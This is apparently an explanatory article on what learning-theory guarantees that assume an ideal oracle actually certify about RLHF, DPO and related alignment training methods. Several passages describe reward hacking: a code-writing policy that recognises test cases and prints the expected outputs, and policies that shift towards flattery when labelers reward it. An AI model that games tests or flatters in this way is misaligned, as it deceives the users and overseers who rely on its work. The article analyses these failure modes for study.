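# What guarantees that assume an ideal optimizer certify about deployed alignment methods

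## What a guarantee relative to an oracle says

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers mostly pursue it through training, and computer scientists have proved many theorems about what such training can achieve. Many of these theorems describe an idealized method in which one component, the oracle, solves a hard problem perfectly or to a stated accuracy. They show that the method as a whole then has a desirable property. Deployed systems rarely contain an oracle. They usually have a neural network in its place, trained for as long as the budget allowed.

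### Policies, rewards and regret

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) has a toy example, a news website called SimpleNews, that illustrates most of the vocabulary. When a visitor arrives, the site has some information about the visit, such as the location and the time of day, which makes up the *context*. The site then picks one of four topics (politics, sports, tech or arts) and shows the top headline for it. The choice of topic is the *action*. If the visitor clicks within 20 seconds, the site records a *reward* of 1, and otherwise 0. Reward is the number that the method is designed to maximize. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each context. "Sports in the evening, politics the rest of the day" is a policy, and so is a neural network that outputs a probability for each of the four topics.

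Theorists call this a *contextual bandit*. The headline shown on one visit does not affect what visitors want later, and the site sees the outcome only for the headline it showed, so it never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on tech. If today's headline does change what the visitor wants tomorrow, the site faces a *Markov decision process* instead. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) defines such a process as having states, actions and a transition function that the learner does not know. This function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A good policy may now give up a click today for several next week. In either setting, reinforcement learning means learning a policy by acting and observing rewards.

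*Regret* measures how much reward the learner missed. For a class Π of candidate policies and T visitors, the textbook defines it as

regret = T × (average reward of the best policy in Π) − (total reward the learner collected).

If the best policy in Π earns 4 clicks per 100 visitors, it would collect 400 clicks from 10,000 visitors, so a site that collected 330 while it was learning has a regret of 70. Papers on alignment often measure regret only for the final policy, as the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy that training produced. In both cases, regret depends on the comparison that the theorist picks. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) compares against the best of all possible predictors. The SimpleNews definition compares only against Π, so a site with zero regret still performs badly if every policy in Π is bad.

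A *convergence guarantee* is a theorem that a procedure approaches a stated solution as time, data or capacity grows. Some regret bounds imply convergence. If total regret grows no faster than the square root of T, the average regret per visitor shrinks towards zero, so the site's average performance approaches that of the best policy in Π. A convergence guarantee alone is weaker than such a bound because it doesn't limit how much time, data or capacity the procedure needs to perform well.

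### Why theorists assume an oracle

An algorithm called Exp4 keeps expected regret on SimpleNews within a constant multiple of √(K T log|Π|), where K is the number of actions and |Π| is the number of policies. This is a strong result because the bound grows so slowly with the number of policies. With 1,000 distinct contexts and four topics, there are 4^1000 possible policies, a number with 603 digits, but its natural logarithm is only about 1,386, so Exp4 needs a modest amount of data. However, its running time per visitor grows in proportion to |Π|, which makes it too slow to use on this example.

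The usual way out is to assume a subroutine. Give it a table of past visitors with a reward for every topic, and it returns the policy in Π with the highest total. This is the oracle, and the textbook's simplest method calls it once:

1. Show random topics to the first N visitors.
2. For each of them, multiply the reward for the topic shown by K and enter 0 for the others, which gives the right values on average.
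3. Hand the table to the oracle, and use the policy it returns for everyone who comes later.

If the oracle is exact and N is well chosen, the regret is at most of order T^(2/3) × (K log(|Π|T))^(1/3). This rate is worse than Exp4's, but achieving it takes a tiny fraction of the computation. Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, later reached the statistically optimal rate with roughly √(KT/log|Π|) oracle calls over all T rounds. Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, still assume an exact optimization oracle when they prove a near-optimal bound for losses that an adversary fixes before play.

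Each of these methods is a *reduction*. It turns a hard learning problem into easier ones, solves those, and converts their solutions into a solution to the hard problem, with a bound relating the error on the easier problems to the error on the hard one. Here the hard problem is learning while acting, and the easier one is finding the best policy for a finished table. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it is computationally efficient and provably correct when it can query the oracle. They state that access to an oracle "is fundamentally an assumption".

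Theorists assume an oracle mainly so that they can study how much data a problem needs separately from how much computation it needs. The two can differ greatly, as Exp4 shows. *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (2018) criticized earlier work on reinforcement learning from images and text for counting samples and ignoring computation, and proposed algorithms that hand their computation to standard optimization routines. For language models, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts the rewards a method requests separately from the responses it samples. It discusses XPO, which needs few rewards, but nobody knows whether XPO's training objective can be minimized in polynomial time, even in a simple setting.

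Golowich and colleagues give a further reason for assuming an oracle. Supervised learning, which means predicting labels from examples, is often easy in practice, but theorists cannot explain why, and they believe it is intractable in the worst case for many useful model classes. A proof that had to account for all the computation would get stuck on this step. So theorists assume the step can be done and study what follows, much as cryptographers build on hardness assumptions they cannot prove. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) measures an algorithm's computation by the number of supervised-learning calls it makes, at the tightest accuracy that any call requires. The assumption seems reasonable when the oracle resembles ordinary supervised learning but is much less safe otherwise, and Golowich and colleagues complain that the choice of oracle in reinforcement learning is typically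 ad hoc.

The word "oracle" has other uses. In complexity theory, it means a black box that answers any instance of some problem in a single step, even a problem that no computer can solve. Alignment theorists sometimes model a human judge as an oracle that the method can question, and they count the questions in their proofs. The judge supplies information that the method could not get by itself, whereas the SimpleNews oracle stands in for a computation on data the method already has. In AI safety, "oracle AI" refers to a proposal to build an AI and use it only to answer questions, which is unrelated to the assumptions of these theorems.

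### How deployed alignment training works

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model trained to predict web text. They collect good responses to prompts, called demonstrations, and train the model to imitate them. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref. It is a policy in the sense above because, given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every response y.

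Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that outputs a score r(x, y). The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, according to which

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher should win 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

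In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The prompt is the context and the whole response is a single action. Lambert likens this set-up to a bandit problem because the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the last response. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT used with slight changes, with about 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

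Developers do not let the model chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from π_ref, which gives the *KL-regularized objective*:

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation E runs over prompts and over responses that π generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

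This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting π_opt into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt), averaged over prompts. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π_opt. It follows that the regret of any policy on this objective is β times its KL divergence from π_opt.

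A made-up prompt with only three possible responses shows how the formula behaves.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal at β = 1 | Optimal at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 70% | 41% | 10% |
| Better | 1 | 29% | 47% | 31% |
| Best | 3 | 1% | 12% | 59% |

A smaller β moves more probability to the highest-reward response. But the reference policy always affects the result, and any response it gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

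With three responses anyone can compute Z(x). With responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about 10^470 terms. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by improving the policy step by step from samples. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, *direct preference optimization* (DPO). They solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and put this into the Bradley-Terry model. The Z(x) term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on a fixed set of comparisons, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser:

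−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its algebra is exact, but gradient descent still has to find the minimum of the loss on a finite dataset, and that minimum need not be π_opt for the true reward. DPO is therefore not guaranteed to solve the RLHF problem exactly, though people sometimes describe it that way.

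In the recipes that Lambert documents up to 2026, preference training is one of several stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and some train specialist models and then distill them into one. The leading companies have not published their full recipes. A theorem about the KL-regularized objective therefore covers at most one part of a deployed model's training.

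### The form of the guarantee and its three gaps

An oracle-relative guarantee is a conditional statement:

*If the oracle meets its specification, and the other assumptions hold, then the stated quantity meets the stated bound.*

Foster and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for an algorithm called SpannerSampling. They assume an oracle that draws responses from π_ref, and a source of rewards whose average for each response is the true reward. They also assume that the best policy belongs to a particular simple class. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the final policy has regret of at most ε on the KL-regularized objective. An argument from such a theorem to the safety of a deployed system can fail at three points.

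The real component may not meet the oracle's specification, and how much this matters depends heavily on the oracle. The sampling oracle in this theorem requires almost no idealization, because a language model already draws responses from π_ref. An oracle that returned π_opt would be a much stronger assumption, since training produces some other policy at an unknown distance from it.

**Another assumption may fail even if the oracle is perfect.** The SimpleNews bounds assume that visitors come from a fixed distribution. The textbook estimates that this roughly holds for a week at a time, since interests change, as when interest in sports rises during an Olympics. The policy class of Foster and colleagues can represent a language model in which training changes only the last layer, but developers often train all the layers. A method can still work when an assumption is false. The regret bounds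 for the algorithm LinUCB assume that rewards are linear in the features, and the textbook reports that it works well in practice even where they are not. The evidence for that comes from experiments, because the theorem does not cover those cases.

**The guaranteed quantity may not be safety.** SimpleNews maximizes clicks, which the textbook calls "a convenient proxy" for things like long-term customer satisfaction. In Foster and colleagues' theorem, the true reward is the average reward given by the feedback source, which may be a human labeler. If labelers tend to prefer a flattering wrong answer to an unwelcome correct one, the optimal policy shifts probability towards flattery, and a method with zero regret reproduces that shift exactly. Better optimization doesn't correct this, because the error is in the objective.

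## Identifying the oracle and the promise in a theorem

Anyone who wants to look for these gaps in a particular paper first has to work out what its theorem assumes and what it promises. Abstracts rarely give enough detail. They tend to state the rate of the bound, while the specification of the oracle sits in a numbered assumption or a single line of pseudocode. Five questions usually bring it out:

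1. Which problem does the oracle solve?
2. Does it solve the problem exactly or approximately, and how does the theorem measure the error?
3. On which inputs must it work?
4. Does the result describe the algorithm's average over training, its final policy, or the one model that a developer has trained?
5. What is the comparison policy, and would a system that matched it be safe?

### Accuracy, inputs and the thing described

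*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical specification of an approximate oracle. The oracle receives a weighted history of the environment's past choices and returns an action whose total reward on that history is within ε of the best. The paper's algorithm calls the oracle once per round, and over T rounds the error adds εT to the regret bound. Because the error is additive, the same ε becomes ten times more demanding if a developer multiplies every reward by ten.

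Other theorems measure the error as a fraction of the optimum, an average squared error or a KL divergence, and an error that is small in one measure can be large in another. On the KL-regularized objective, a policy's regret is β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, so with β = 0.02, a regret of 0.01 corresponds to a divergence of 0.5. A policy with that divergence could completely omit responses that make up 39% of the optimal policy's output.

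The question about inputs matters because reductions often call the oracle on artificial problems. The algorithm of Dudík and colleagues adds randomly generated history to the real history before each call, which keeps the learner from switching actions too often. They point out that a developer can use a fast heuristic that already works well as the oracle, and that the reduction will benefit from the expertise behind it. That is a fair reason to try the method, but the bound applies only if the heuristic is accurate on the mixture of real and generated history, and good results on real data alone don't establish that.

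Theorems also differ in whether they bound the average regret over training or the regret of the final policy. If the average is small, a policy picked at random from the run has small expected regret, but the last policy may still be bad. A theorem about the final policy addresses this, but it normally holds with probability 1 − δ over the randomness of training, so a developer who has trained one model can't tell from the theorem whether the bound failed for that run. The bound usually averages over prompts as well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a regret of 0.01 could still give the worst possible answer on 1% of prompts.

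### The comparison policy

The earlier example with three responses shows how much the meaning of zero regret depends on the comparison policy. Suppose the prompt asks for a program, and the response with reward 3 is a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected outputs. The reference policy cheats in this way 1% of the time. The policy that maximizes reward alone always cheats. The KL-regularized optimum cheats 12% of the time at β = 1 and 59% of the time at β = 0.5. A comparison policy that followed a rule against such programs would never cheat. A learner could have zero regret against any one of these policies, and a paper could fairly report that as a success.

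It seems natural, then, to build safety rules into the comparison. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) does this for a bandit in which every block of w consecutive actions must belong to an allowed set. It compares the learner with the best sequence of actions that obeys this constraint, and the learner must obey it too, even while exploring. One application is routing queries among language models within a cost budget.

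The stricter comparison can make a useful regret bound impossible. Hosseini and colleagues construct a case where a learner can't move between two steady behaviors without breaking the constraint. Every permitted learner then has a regret of at least T under one of two possible rewards, so it never catches up. To get a useful bound, they assume that the learner can always move between steady behaviors in a limited number of steps, and that it has two exact oracles, one that picks a promising action and one that returns a permitted path to it. If the second oracle made a mistake, the learner could break the constraint, so even the safety property depends on an oracle here.

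Theorists sometimes use a weaker comparison because a stronger one is infeasible, but low regret against a weaker comparison is easier to achieve and means less. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, uses "smoothed benchmarks" for problems with very many unstructured actions, where competing with the single best action is intractable. Dudík and colleagues compare their learner with the best fixed action in hindsight, which may be a poor standard if the environment changes a lot.

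### A catalogue of oracles

Most oracles in this literature belong to one of seven types.

| Oracle | Specification | Nearest real component |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimization | Given a weighted dataset, return the candidate with the lowest total loss | Gradient descent on a classifier |
| Regression | Given examples with numerical targets, return the function in a class that fits them best | Training a network to predict rewards |
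| Planning | Given a model of the environment and an objective, return the best policy | Dynamic programming on small problems, search on large ones |
| Policy optimization | Given a reward function and the chance to act, return a near-best policy | Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO |
| Posterior sampling | Given data, draw a reward function or model at random, with probability matching its plausibility | Random noise around a linear fit, or an ensemble of networks |
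| Response sampling | Given a prompt, draw a response from a stated policy | A language model generating text |
| Best response or equilibrium | Given an opponent, return the strategy that does best against it, or return strategies that no player can improve alone | Self-play training |

An oracle's name doesn't reliably show which kind of oracle a theorem assumes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses "planning oracle" and "policy-optimization oracle" for the same component. The table distinguishes between a planner, which already has a model of the environment, and a policy optimizer, which has to learn by acting. The oracle's specification determines which one a theorem needs.

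Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard choice for training language models, improves a policy in small steps and can fall well short of an exact oracle. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Even with direct access to this reward, PPO earned less of it than DPO did at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Since no policy can beat the optimum, PPO must not have reached it.

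The difficulty of supplying a response-sampling oracle depends on the policy. Sampling from π_ref takes one run of the model, but sampling from the KL-regularized optimum is much harder. Developers sometimes approximate the optimum with *best-of-N*, which means sampling N responses from the reference model and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. In a dialogue experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, the benefit levelled off at about N = 128. They consider the method impractical even at moderate N, because every query requires generating N responses.

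Equilibrium oracles are relevant when no reward function fits people's preferences. Suppose people prefer short answers to detailed ones 60% of the time, detailed answers to illustrated ones 60% of the time, and illustrated answers to short ones 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Theorists then replace the optimal policy with a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. In this example, choosing among the three styles with equal probability is a von Neumann winner. Training by debate also aims at an equilibrium, and it adds a human judge, whom some theorems also treat as an oracle.

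### A policy optimizer called in every round

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns a task from comparisons of whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is linear in d known features. Each round of their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), has four steps:

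1. Fit the reward parameters to all the comparisons so far.
2. Draw new reward parameters at random from a Gaussian distribution that is wider where the data are thin.
3. Call the oracle to get a policy for the drawn reward.
4. Run this policy and the previous one, and ask a person which trajectory is better.

The fitting step is also an exact optimization, but the problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. The oracle in the third step is the demanding assumption. It must return, in polynomial time, a policy that is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ε, δ and choice of reward parameters. The algorithm sets ε to 1/√T, so a run of T = 10,000 rounds needs 10,000 calls, each accurate to within 0.01.

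The oracle is assumed to work for "every choice of reward parameters," and RPO uses it to optimize random variations on the best current guess at what people want. In one variant of the algorithm, the Gaussian is centered on zero, so the drawn rewards may have no relation to human preferences. The agent then acts on the resulting policies to collect comparisons. This is harmless when the task is balancing a pole on a simulated cart, but it would be harder to accept from a capable agent with access to real systems.

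Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove separate results for the two variants. When the Gaussian is centered on the current estimate, the total regret during training is at most of order √(κd³T), ignoring logarithms. When it is centered on zero, the final policy is within about √(κd³/T) of the best, but regret during training can grow in proportion to T because the policies the agent tries may be very bad. Because each theorem covers a different variant, citing both in support of the same training run would be a mistake. Whether one algorithm can achieve both bounds is an open question.

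The constant κ is large when some trajectories are much better than others, because people comparing them nearly always give the same answer and the learner gets little information from each comparison. If scores can differ by up to 10 points, κ is about 22,000.

Both theorems compare the learner with the best of all policies for the true reward. Neither includes a KL penalty or a constraint, so in the programming example a perfect learner would always cheat if the true reward favored cheating.

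The assumption provably holds in some settings, including problems with few states, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues name PPO as a common choice for the optimizer in practice. They tested the method on a simulated cart and pole, with 30 PPO steps per round and preferences they generated from the task's built-in reward. The method did about as well as PPO trained directly on that reward. This is encouraging, but because both policies were trained with PPO, the comparison doesn't measure how far either was from the best possible policy, which is what ε refers to.

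### Exploration that depends on the reference policy

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use the word "oracle" only for the human annotator. The optimization oracle appears in their pseudocode as two uses of "arg max". In each round, the algorithm samples one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy, and a person compares them. It then looks through all reward functions with values between 0 and r_max for the one that maximizes

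fit to the comparisons + bonus × (best achievable value under this reward, relative to the current policy).

The next policy is the exact KL-regularized optimum for that reward. The bonus makes the algorithm optimistic because it favors rewards under which some response would be much better than the current policy's responses. Both maximizations have to be exact. The policy has a closed form, but the reward is harder to find. The fit is concave in the rewards and the bonus is convex, so gradient ascent on their sum can get stuck at a local maximum.

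The comparison policy is the KL-regularized optimum for the true reward, which depends on the reference policy. To get a simple bound, Li and Yan assume a link between that policy and human preferences. Whenever people prefer one response to another by odds of at least τ to 1, the reference policy must give the preferred response at least 1/c times the probability of the other. The total regret is then at most of order

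τ + c^β × T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in r_max, log T and the number of possible responses, A.

They consider the assumption reasonable because developers fine-tune the reference policy on human demonstrations. However, it must hold for every pair of responses, and the probabilities of long responses can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. How much this matters depends on β. If c is a million, c^β is a million at β = 1 but only about 1.3 at β = 0.02, roughly the value Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT. A poor reference policy therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly when β is small. But a small β also moves the comparison policy closer to pure reward maximization, where the reference policy offers the least protection against a flawed reward.

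The theorem covers a bandit with no prompts, and its bound grows too quickly with A, the number of possible responses, to be read directly as a guarantee for language models. Even without a KL penalty, the bound contains a term of order A²√T, where T is the number of comparisons. With 1,000 possible responses, this term drops below the trivial bound of order T only after about 10^12 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result is best read as a claim about how to explore, and it is informative as such because Li and Yan also prove that some earlier methods explore badly even with exact oracles.

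One of these methods is VPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. In their example, the reference policy gives equal probability to three responses, one good and two bad. With probability 4/9, the first comparison leaves out the good response. The data then carry no information about it, and the exact maximizer of VPO's optimistic objective gives it the lowest possible reward and one of the others the highest. The next policy almost never produces the good response, so the next comparison probably leaves it out as well. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the optimum for about exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, even though the oracle maximizes the objective exactly in every round. If r_max/β is 20, that is more than 240 million rounds.

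### Model-based learning with two oracles

Hu and colleagues split the computation between an estimation oracle, which learns a model of the environment from data, and a planning oracle, which chooses policies using that model. They first treat problems with finitely many states and actions, then extend the method to *linear Markov decision processes*, where transition probabilities and average rewards are linear in known features and the number of states can be infinite. For each batch of training, the algorithm fixes a mixture of policies, uses it to collect trajectories, and passes them to the estimation oracle.

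In the linear setting, the estimation oracle only has to return a model whose average squared error, in predicting rewards and next-state probabilities, shrinks as the batch grows. The average is over the situations that the same mixture of policies visits. This is close to ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset. Hu and colleagues contrast it with online estimation oracles, which must keep predicting well while the learner's own choices change the data, and which nobody yet knows how to build for deep networks. But their theorem also requires realizability, meaning that the class of candidate models contains the true environment.

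The planning oracle is much stronger. It must find the exact best mixture of policies for an unusual objective, the estimated reward plus a term that encourages exploring many directions in feature space. Hu and colleagues specify that the oracle reaches this optimum.

The algorithm calls its oracles very rarely. With a million trajectories of 10 steps each, its schedule has 4 epochs, which comes to 40 estimation calls and at most 44 planning calls. Over a million rounds, RPO would call its oracle a million times. But the planning calls must all be exact, while RPO's calls can be slightly wrong. The number of calls indicates how much computation is needed, and has little to do with how strong the assumption is.

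Total regret in the linear setting grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many trajectories. With finitely many states and actions, total regret grows as √T, so 4 times as many are enough. Both results concern the average over training. The comparison policy is again the best policy for the stated reward, and it is not constrained to stay near a trusted starting point. Hu and colleagues leave practical implementation to future work, so there is no real component to check yet.

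### The oracle inside DPO

DPO, the method that trains directly on comparisons, relies on a policy optimizer, as a step-by-step reading of the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues shows. Its code contains no such optimizer, so the method looks like plain supervised learning.

The first step of the derivation starts from π_opt, the policy that exactly maximizes the KL-regularized objective. The proof that π_opt is the maximizer lets π range over all probability distributions on responses, which Rafailov and colleagues call "a general non-parametric policy class". The rest of the derivation requires π_opt itself, not just a policy close to it.

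Step 2 rearranges the formula for π_opt to express the reward in terms of the ratio of π_opt to π_ref, plus a term in Z(x). The reference policy must give every response a positive probability, or the ratio is undefined.

*Step 3: assume Bradley-Terry.* If people's choices depend only on the difference between the true rewards of two responses, then Z(x) cancels, and

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( β log(π_opt(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_opt(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

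For cyclic preferences, such as those among short, detailed and illustrated answers, no reward function makes this equation true.

*Step 4: fit a network.* The developer doesn't know π_opt, so they substitute a network π_θ and train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss. Recovering π_opt now requires realizability, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces it. It also requires enough comparisons of the right responses and an empirical risk minimization oracle, which finds the parameters with the lowest loss.

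Rafailov and colleagues prove that step 2 loses no generality because every reward function corresponds to some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. But their proof allows any policy, and a network of fixed size can represent only some. If π_opt is not among these, the network that minimizes the loss may not be the one that maximizes the original objective. The loss weights pairs by how often they appear in the dataset, while the objective weights responses by how often the policy produces them.

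When training falls short of the policy-optimization oracle, the optimization error becomes an error in the reward, because every policy that gives all responses positive probability is the exact optimum for some reward. In the three-response example, the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the optimal policy at β = 1 has probabilities of 41%, 47% and 12%. Suppose training stops at 50%, 45% and 5%. This policy is exactly optimal for rewards of 0, 0.78 and 1.95. Saying that DPO produced an optimal policy would be true but useless, because those are not the rewards that people's choices came from.

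The minimization in step 4 can also have no solution. Suppose a labeler compares two responses once. The loss on this pair is −log σ(z), where z is the gap between the rewards that the policy implies for the winner and the loser. The loss keeps falling as z grows and never reaches a minimum, so an exact oracle would have nothing to return. Increasingly good optimizers could push the loser's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β. Many labels on each pair would fix this, because some labelers would choose the other response. With few labels, the outcome depends on when the developer stops training, which the derivation does not cover.

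The reference policy can also differ from the one in the theory. Developers often reuse public comparisons whose responses came from a model they don't have. Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a substitute on the winning responses, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. Later experiments have measured how far DPO departs from its derivation in practice.

The table gives the answers for all four methods. DOERL is Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi's algorithm, and its entries refer to the linear setting.

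| Question | RPO | Uncertainty-based exploration (Theorem with a reference-policy assumption) | DOERL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the oracle solve? | Finds a policy for a given reward | Finds an optimistic reward that fits the comparisons, then its optimal policy | Estimates a model, then finds the best mixture of policies for it | Finds the network with the lowest loss on the comparisons |
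| How accurate is it? | Within 1/√T of optimal, with high probability | Exact | Small average squared error for estimation, exact for planning | Exact |
| On which inputs? | Any reward parameters, including random ones | Any comparisons that arise in training | Batches from a fixed mixture of policies, and every model estimated from them | One finite dataset |
| What else must hold? | Bradley-Terry, reward linear in known features | Bradley-Terry, no prompts, reference policy roughly in line with human preferences | True environment in the model class, linear structure | Bradley-Terry, positive reference probabilities, π_opt within the network's reach, enough data |
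| What does the result describe? | Average over training or the final policy, in separate variants | Average over training | Average over training | Final policy, as the data grow without limit |
| What is the comparison policy? | Best policy for the true reward | KL-regularized optimum for the true reward | Best policy for the stated reward | KL-regularized optimum for the true reward |
| Would matching it be safe? | Only if the highest-reward behavior is safe | Only if reward and reference policy together make harmful responses rare enough | Only if the highest-reward behavior is safe | Only if reward and reference policy together make harmful responses rare enough |
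| What is the nearest real component? | PPO | Gradient-based training of a reward model and a policy | Supervised learning and an approximate planner, so far untested | Gradient descent, stopped at some point |

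## Carrying the oracle's error through the bound

Three of the four methods in that comparison assume at least one exact oracle, which real training doesn't supply. But a developer can sometimes estimate how far the real component falls short and work out how much of the guarantee remains. In the mildest case, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error, as it does for the online learner of Dudík and colleagues. Other theorems multiply the error by a large factor, which can make the bound *vacuous*, meaning no smaller than the worst value the quantity could take. Sometimes the guarantee disappears, because a small error in every round stops the learner from ever catching up with the comparison policy.

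### Errors in a reduction

The bounds for reductions are explicit formulas for how errors carry over. Beygelzimer and colleagues illustrate this with *one-against-all*, which uses yes/no classifiers to sort examples into k classes. To recognize handwritten digits, a developer trains ten classifiers, one per digit, and the method picks the digit whose classifier outputs "yes". If several or none do, it picks at random among the tied digits.

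Let ε be the average error rate of the ten classifiers. The error rate of the whole method is at most (k − 1)ε, for these reasons:

- If the only mistake is a "no" from the correct digit's classifier, all ten digits tie, and the random pick is wrong with probability 9/10.
- If the only mistake is a "yes" from a wrong digit's classifier, two digits tie, and the pick is wrong with probability 1/2.
- When several classifiers are wrong about the same image, the damage per mistake is at most 1/2.

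Each mistake therefore adds at most 9/10 to the chance of a wrong answer. The ten classifiers together make 10ε mistakes per image on average, so the method's error rate is at most 9ε. If the classifiers are wrong 1% of the time, the method could be wrong up to 9% of the time.

The factor depends on the reduction as well as the oracle. A missed "yes" does nearly twice as much damage as a false one, so a developer can weight the training data to make "yes" more likely. This lowers the bound to roughly kε/2, or 5% here, and Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the weighting also helps in practice. *The State of the Reduction*, a blog post by their co-author John Langford, lists a method based on error-correcting codes whose bound is 4ε for any number of classes.

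All of these are *error reductions*, in which a low error on the easy problems implies a low error on the hard one. They are of little use when a low error is impossible. Suppose the images are so blurred that no digit has a probability above 50%. Each classifier then does best by always outputting "no". Their average error is 10%, because each image shows one of the ten digits, and the bound for the whole method is 90%, which is the same as the error from guessing at random.

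A *regret reduction* handles noise by subtracting unavoidable error from each side of the bound. The reduction is *consistent* if zero regret on the easy problems always gives zero regret on the hard one. One-against-all with yes/no classifiers is not consistent. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 46%, 27% and 27%. The best classifiers all output "no", so the method guesses at random and is wrong 67% of the time, whereas always choosing the most likely class would be wrong 54% of the time. The method therefore has a regret of 13 percentage points even though every classifier has zero regret.

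Beygelzimer and colleagues repair this by training each component to estimate the probability of its class, with squared error as the loss, and picking the class with the highest estimate. The new bound also has a short proof. Suppose the method picks a class whose true probability is lower than the best one's by a gap g. Its estimate for that class must then be at least as high as its estimate for the best class. The least inaccurate estimates that allow this put both classes halfway between their true probabilities, so that each is off by g/2. The two squared errors add up to g²/2, which is g²/(2k) when averaged over all k estimates. So if the average squared-error regret is r, then g²/(2k) ≤ r, and

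regret of the whole method ≤ √(2kr).

With k = 10, estimates that are typically off by one percentage point have r = 0.0001, and the bound is 4.5%. Because the bound scales with the square root of r, lowering it to 1% requires r = 0.000005, which is 20 times smaller. No tighter formula is possible, since the halfway estimates reach this one. Even so, the regression version did better than the yes/no version in an experiment with linear predictors on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

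*Alternative Machine Learning Reductions Definitions*, another post on Langford's blog, points out that r is measured against the best of all predictors, so if the network can't represent that predictor, part of r remains however good the optimizer is.

In both versions of one-against-all, the developer can write down all ten problems before training starts. *Adaptive reductions* instead create each problem from the solutions to earlier ones. Boosting, for example, trains a sequence of weak classifiers on data that it reweights after each step, and its bound assumes that every classifier beats random guessing on its own reweighted data. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that adaptive methods can compound errors and may create problems that are too hard, although boosting has been very effective in practice. Their last category, *optimization-oracle reductions*, includes the SimpleNews methods,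 which use an oracle to decide what data to gather next, so a mistake by the oracle can affect the data that would have corrected it.

### Errors in planning

Many planning methods for Markov decision processes work with *values*. The value of a state is the total reward a policy collects from that state on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Given the best achievable value of every state, a planner could act optimally by being *greedy*, which means picking the action in each state with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state.

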